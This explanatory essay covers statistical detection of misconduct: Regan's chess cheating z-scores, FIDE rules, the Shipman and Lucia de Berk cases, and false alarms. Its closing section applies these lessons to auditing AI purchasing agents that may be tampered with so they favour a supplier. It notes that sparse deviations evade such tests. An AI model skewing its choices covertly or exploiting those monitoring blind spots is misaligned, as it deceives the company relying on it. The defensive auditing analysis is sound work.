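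Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, start with an engine's evaluation of every legal move. Let δ be how much worse a move is than the best one, in units of a pawn and after some rescaling. The move's probability is

p = p₀^(1/y), with y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

where p₀ is the probability of the best move, set so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The sensitivity s is smaller for players who notice small differences, and the consistency c is higher for players who avoid bad mistakes. Regan and Haworth fitted both numbers to games between players with nearly the same rating.

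Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the second and third are worse than the best by 0.1 and 0.5 pawns. With the fitted values, a grandmaster rated 2500 plays the three moves with probabilities of about 67%, 32% and 2%. For a club player rated 1600, the probabilities are 60%, 32% and 8%. The two players find the best move almost equally often, but the club player chooses the worst move about five times as often.

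The baseline also depends on the positions. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) gives the example of a 1979 tournament in Montreal that Mikhail Tal and Anatoly Karpov won jointly. Tal matched the engine's first choice on 61.6% of his moves, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest. But the model predicted only 51.0% for Karpov in the positions he faced, so his rate was close to normal for him. An auditor who compared raw match rates would have made the same error as one who ignores the mix of urgent and routine orders.

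To test a player, Regan adds up the predicted probabilities r of matching the engine's first choice and compares the total with the actual number of matches:

z = (matches − Σr) / √(Σr(1−r))

For example, a player with a 55% chance of matching the reference move in each of 200 positions should match 110 times on average, with a standard deviation of 7.0. A player who matches 138 times has a z-score of about 4. An honest player scores at least this high about once in 31,574 times, so an audit of 100,000 honest players that used this threshold would flag about three.

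The z-score calculation assumes that moves are independent, but players follow plans that span several moves. In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan (2022) therefore lowers each z-score by 10–15%, an amount he determined from millions of trials on resampled games. Without this adjustment, a z-score threshold of 4 would flag roughly 16 to 34 of 100,000 honest players instead of the expected three.

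The original study's predictions were fairly accurate. The largest error among recent games was for players rated 1900, who matched the engine 45.0% of the time instead of the predicted 46.5%. Errors in this direction favour the accused, because they make an honest player's score slightly lower than it should be.

### From a z-score to the odds of cheating

The probability that a flagged player cheated depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that about one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, and one in 50 to 100 online. The table uses rates of 1 in 10,000 in person and 1 in 100 online, and assumes that every cheater reaches the threshold.

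| z-score | How often an honest player reaches it | Cheaters per honest player flagged, in person | Cheaters per honest player flagged, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 | 320 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 9 | 940 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 | 35,000 |

The assumption that every cheater reaches the threshold is too generous. If only a tenth do, the figures in the last two columns fall by a factor of ten, and a score of 5 in an in-person game gives odds of about 35 to 1 that the player cheated. The threshold fixes how often honest players are flagged, so a test that misses more cheaters gives weaker odds. This contradicts Regan's argument that low sensitivity doesn't matter because it also makes false positives rarer.

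FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) presume cheating at a z-score above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online, even without other evidence. The player then has to rebut the presumption. With other evidence, a score of 2.50 can support a case. The standard of proof is "comfortable satisfaction", which FIDE's earlier *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2018) place between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

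The other evidence has to be relevant to cheating. Regan gives the example of a player found with a phone during a game. So few honest players carry one that hardly any of those who do would also have a high score by chance. Wearing green sneakers may be just as rare, but it has nothing to do with cheating, so an investigator who counted it would be picking a coincidence after the fact. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on an unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating.

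Most high scores should lead only to a closer look. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) separates a quick screening test from a full test that takes hours per game. The screening test uses broad averages for each rating, while the full test models the positions the player faced. The full test most often shows that those positions had more obvious moves than usual, which often brings a high screening score back to normal. In 2023, one of the highest screening scores belonged to a player rated in the 1400s who had won only 4 points out of 9. At the 2025 World Cup, officials monitored players more closely if their measured play was far above their rating (The Bridge, 2025).

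### Cheating on a few moves

The method can miss cheating that other evidence has revealed. At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller received engine moves from an accomplice, who later confessed to helping with most moves in four games. Regan predicted a match rate of 60.1% on those 71 moves, and the actual rate was 71.8%. That gives a z-score of only 2.18, which about one honest player in 70 would reach. An investigator would need about 670 moves, or 38 games like these, to detect a difference of this size 90% of the time at a z-score threshold of 5.

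A second statistic, the average size of the player's errors, gave a stronger z-score of 3.37. The scores may differ partly because the accomplice reportedly used another engine, which would often choose a different move of similar quality. FIDE's current procedure combines three tests, including one based on errors and one that counts moves tied for best.

A careful cheater needs much less help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of an engine play each other at the level of a 1500-rated player and let a much stronger engine choose a few of White's moves. Each average score covers a million games, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

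| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move chosen at random | 0.512 |
| Five moves chosen at random | 0.585 |
| One well-chosen move | 0.705 |
| Two well-chosen moves | 0.822 |

The best policy for getting help on a single move compares the gain from help now with the expected gain from waiting. Human players would probably benefit less, because they more often fail to win from a good position. Keren estimates a score of about 0.63 for a human who gets one well-chosen move.

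Suppose such a player makes 30 moves per game that count for the test, with a 55% chance of matching the engine on each, and the help adds one match per game. After g games, the excess is g matches and the standard deviation is 2.7√g, so the z-score averages 5 after about 186 games. By Keren's human estimate, the player would gain more than 20 points over those games. A simple count gives little weight to the choices that matter most, as it would in a purchasing log where ten orders account for most of the money.

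Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, criticise the method for adding up matches regardless of the positions in which they occurred. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of finding the best move in an easy position and a 20% chance in a hard one. The probability of finding only the easy move is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the probability of finding only the hard one is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The method counts both results as one match, although the second is 36 times less likely.

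Regan's z-score provably doesn't change if a player faces the same positions and has the same number of matches with the engine's moves, but those matches occur in harder positions. The new test measures whether good moves tend to follow increases in difficulty, and uses an e-process to add up the evidence from game to game. In a simulation that held the match rate and average error constant, Regan's z-score did no better than guessing. The new test detected 61% of cheaters over 40 games.

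But all the data were artificial, and the simulated cheaters played in the way the statistic was designed to detect. A real player can't move mistakes between positions so neatly. The new statistic was also much worse than a match count at detecting a cheater who got a little help on every move, so Turk and Polson recommend combining the two. Their test had almost no power when an engine helped with five or fewer of 40 moves per game, and Keren found that help with only one or two is very valuable.

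### When suspicion becomes public

Publishing a statistic before checking it can harm innocent people. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik posted lists of players with unusual winning streaks and other figures, which he said called for investigation. Anyone who looks through enough games will find impressive streaks, and experts consulted by FIDE's Fair Play Commission concluded that those of one listed player, Hikaru Nakamura, were consistent with normal play.

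In FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), a panel of three unanimously found Kramnik guilty of bullying. It banned him for two years, with the second suspended, and he could appeal. By a majority, the panel also found him guilty of reckless accusations, because experts had criticised his method and nobody had scientifically validated it. The chair dissented, arguing that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation. The majority held that even if the figures had justified a private inquiry, they did not justify public suspicion of named people. One player reported panic attacks and suicidal thoughts after coming under suspicion.

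### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, killed patients with injections of diamorphine (medical heroin) and certified their deaths as natural. A court convicted him of 15 murders in 2000, and a public inquiry later identified 215 victims between 1975 and 1998, most of them elderly women. At the time, nobody routinely compared death rates between family doctors.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) examined whether such monitoring could have exposed him in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*. They applied Wald's sequential test to deaths among his patients aged over 64. For a test that looks for a doubling of the death rate, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

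(number of deaths) × ln 2 − (expected number of deaths)

The expected number of deaths has to account for the patients' age and sex, because a doctor with older patients will lose more of them. Statisticians call this case-mix adjustment, and it has the same purpose as correcting a purchasing baseline for the mix of orders.

Suppose a doctor is expected to have 20 patient deaths a year but has 40. The score rises by 7.7 a year and reaches an alarm threshold of ln 100, or 4.6, after about seven months on average. With 30 deaths a year, the score rises by only 0.8 a year and takes nearly six years to reach the threshold. An honest doctor whose patients are frailer than their ages suggest could also have 30 deaths a year and would trigger the same alarm.

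For Shipman, the alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors chosen for comparison. Most of his known victims died after 1985, but most were already dead by the start of 1997. The choice of data would therefore have mattered far more than the choice of test. For example, a count of all deaths among a doctor's registered patients includes hospital deaths that the doctor had nothing to do with, and these dilute an excess of deaths at home. The calculation assumes that officials would have received the data promptly and investigated the alarm.

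False alarms would have been a serious problem. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) tested CUSUM charts on the records of 1,009 family doctors. Death rates varied among doctors much more than chance would predict, so the researchers widened the normal range. Even then, 33 doctors, including Shipman, crossed the threshold. Poor data and large numbers of patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explained many of the other alarms.

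Mohammed and colleagues (2004) followed up two doctors with high death rates and found that deaths in nursing homes accounted for the excess. In *The Art of Statistics* (2019), Spiegelhalter describes a doctor whom a pilot monitoring system flagged for a death rate even higher than Shipman's. The doctor worked in a seaside town with many retirement homes and helped dying patients stay at home instead of going to hospital. The high death rate reflected good care, and publishing it could have ruined an innocent doctor's career.

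### Lucia de Berk

The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk was innocent, but a court sentenced her to life in prison in 2003. Colleagues at a children's hospital in The Hague had become suspicious after a baby died in 2001, and the hospital then looked back for other incidents. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2006) describe the resulting calculation in *On the (Ab)use of Statistics in the Legal Case Against the Nurse Lucia de B.*

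De Berk had worked 142 of 1,029 shifts on her ward, and all eight incidents in the data happened during those shifts. If incidents fell on shifts at random, the probability of this would be about one in nine million. The court's expert multiplied it by 27, the number of nurses, because the same coincidence could have happened to any of them. He then multiplied the result by the corresponding probabilities for two wards at another hospital and got one in 342 million.

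Multiplying p-values in this way is wrong. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each of 20 wards would get a combined p-value of about one in a million. Fisher's method, the standard way to combine independent p-values, changes one in 342 million to about one in 1.6 million.

The choice of incidents was a more serious problem. Staff already suspected de Berk when they reviewed old cases, so knowing she had been on duty could affect whether they called an event suspicious. An incident on another nurse's shift was less likely to get the same attention. The total number of deaths was not evidence of murder, since seven patients died on the ward in the three years before she worked there and six in the three years when she did.

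The calculation also assumed that every nurse was equally likely to have an incident on any shift. But nurses work different hours, care for different patients and differ in how readily they call a doctor. Across the three wards, de Berk had 14 incidents, compared with about 3.5 expected from her share of the shifts. If all nurses had the same underlying rate, the probability of 14 or more would be about 1 in 50,000. If the rates instead followed an exponential distribution, with about one nurse in 20 having at least three times the average, the probability would be about 1 in 33.

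*Elementary Statistics on Trial* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2018) uses a model of this kind. Published recalculations range from about one in 25 to one in 50, depending on the data and the assumed differences between nurses. These figures are also uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much nurses' rates varied. If one in 33 is roughly right, about 300 of every 10,000 innocent nurses would have a record like hers. This estimate doesn't correct for the biased choice of incidents. To correct for that, people would have to review all the cases without knowing who was on duty.

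In 2004, an appeal court upheld the life sentence and said it had not relied on the calculation. It relied on medical evidence that de Berk had poisoned a patient, then accepted weaker evidence for the other deaths because they seemed to fit a pattern. Experts later found that the patient had probably died naturally, and a court acquitted de Berk in 2010. Much of the evidence against her came from people who already suspected her, so it was weaker corroboration than independent evidence would have been.

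### Following up a flag on a software agent

An auditor of purchasing agents can avoid the main error in de Berk's case by deciding what counts as a suspicious order before looking at which agent placed it. The nursing-home cases are also a reason to measure how much faithful agents differ from one another. If their shares for supplier C vary for good reasons, a threshold based only on random variation will flag too many faithful agents.

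Regan can use years of chess cases to estimate how many players cheat, but nobody has comparable figures for tilted agents. Without that base rate, a company can't convert a z-score of 4 into the odds that someone tampered with its agent.

Agents are easier to investigate than people because a company can rerun them. Nobody could replay Shipman's visits with another doctor, but an auditor can give the same orders to a flagged agent and a trusted one, or change only the suppliers' names. Fresh trials also remove most chance findings. If ten faithful agents fail an audit with a 1% false alarm rate, the chance that any of them also fails a second, independent audit with the same rate is only about 10%.

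Many agents may also be copies of the same model. If they all share a tilt towards C, the auditor can detect it by combining the logs of 670 copies that placed one order each, although one order is too few to reveal the tilt in any single copy. But the copies can share an innocent reason for departing from the baseline, as the doctors with nursing-home patients did. If 1,000 copies fail an audit, the cause may be one tampered model or one error in the baseline, so the auditor shouldn't treat the failures as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.
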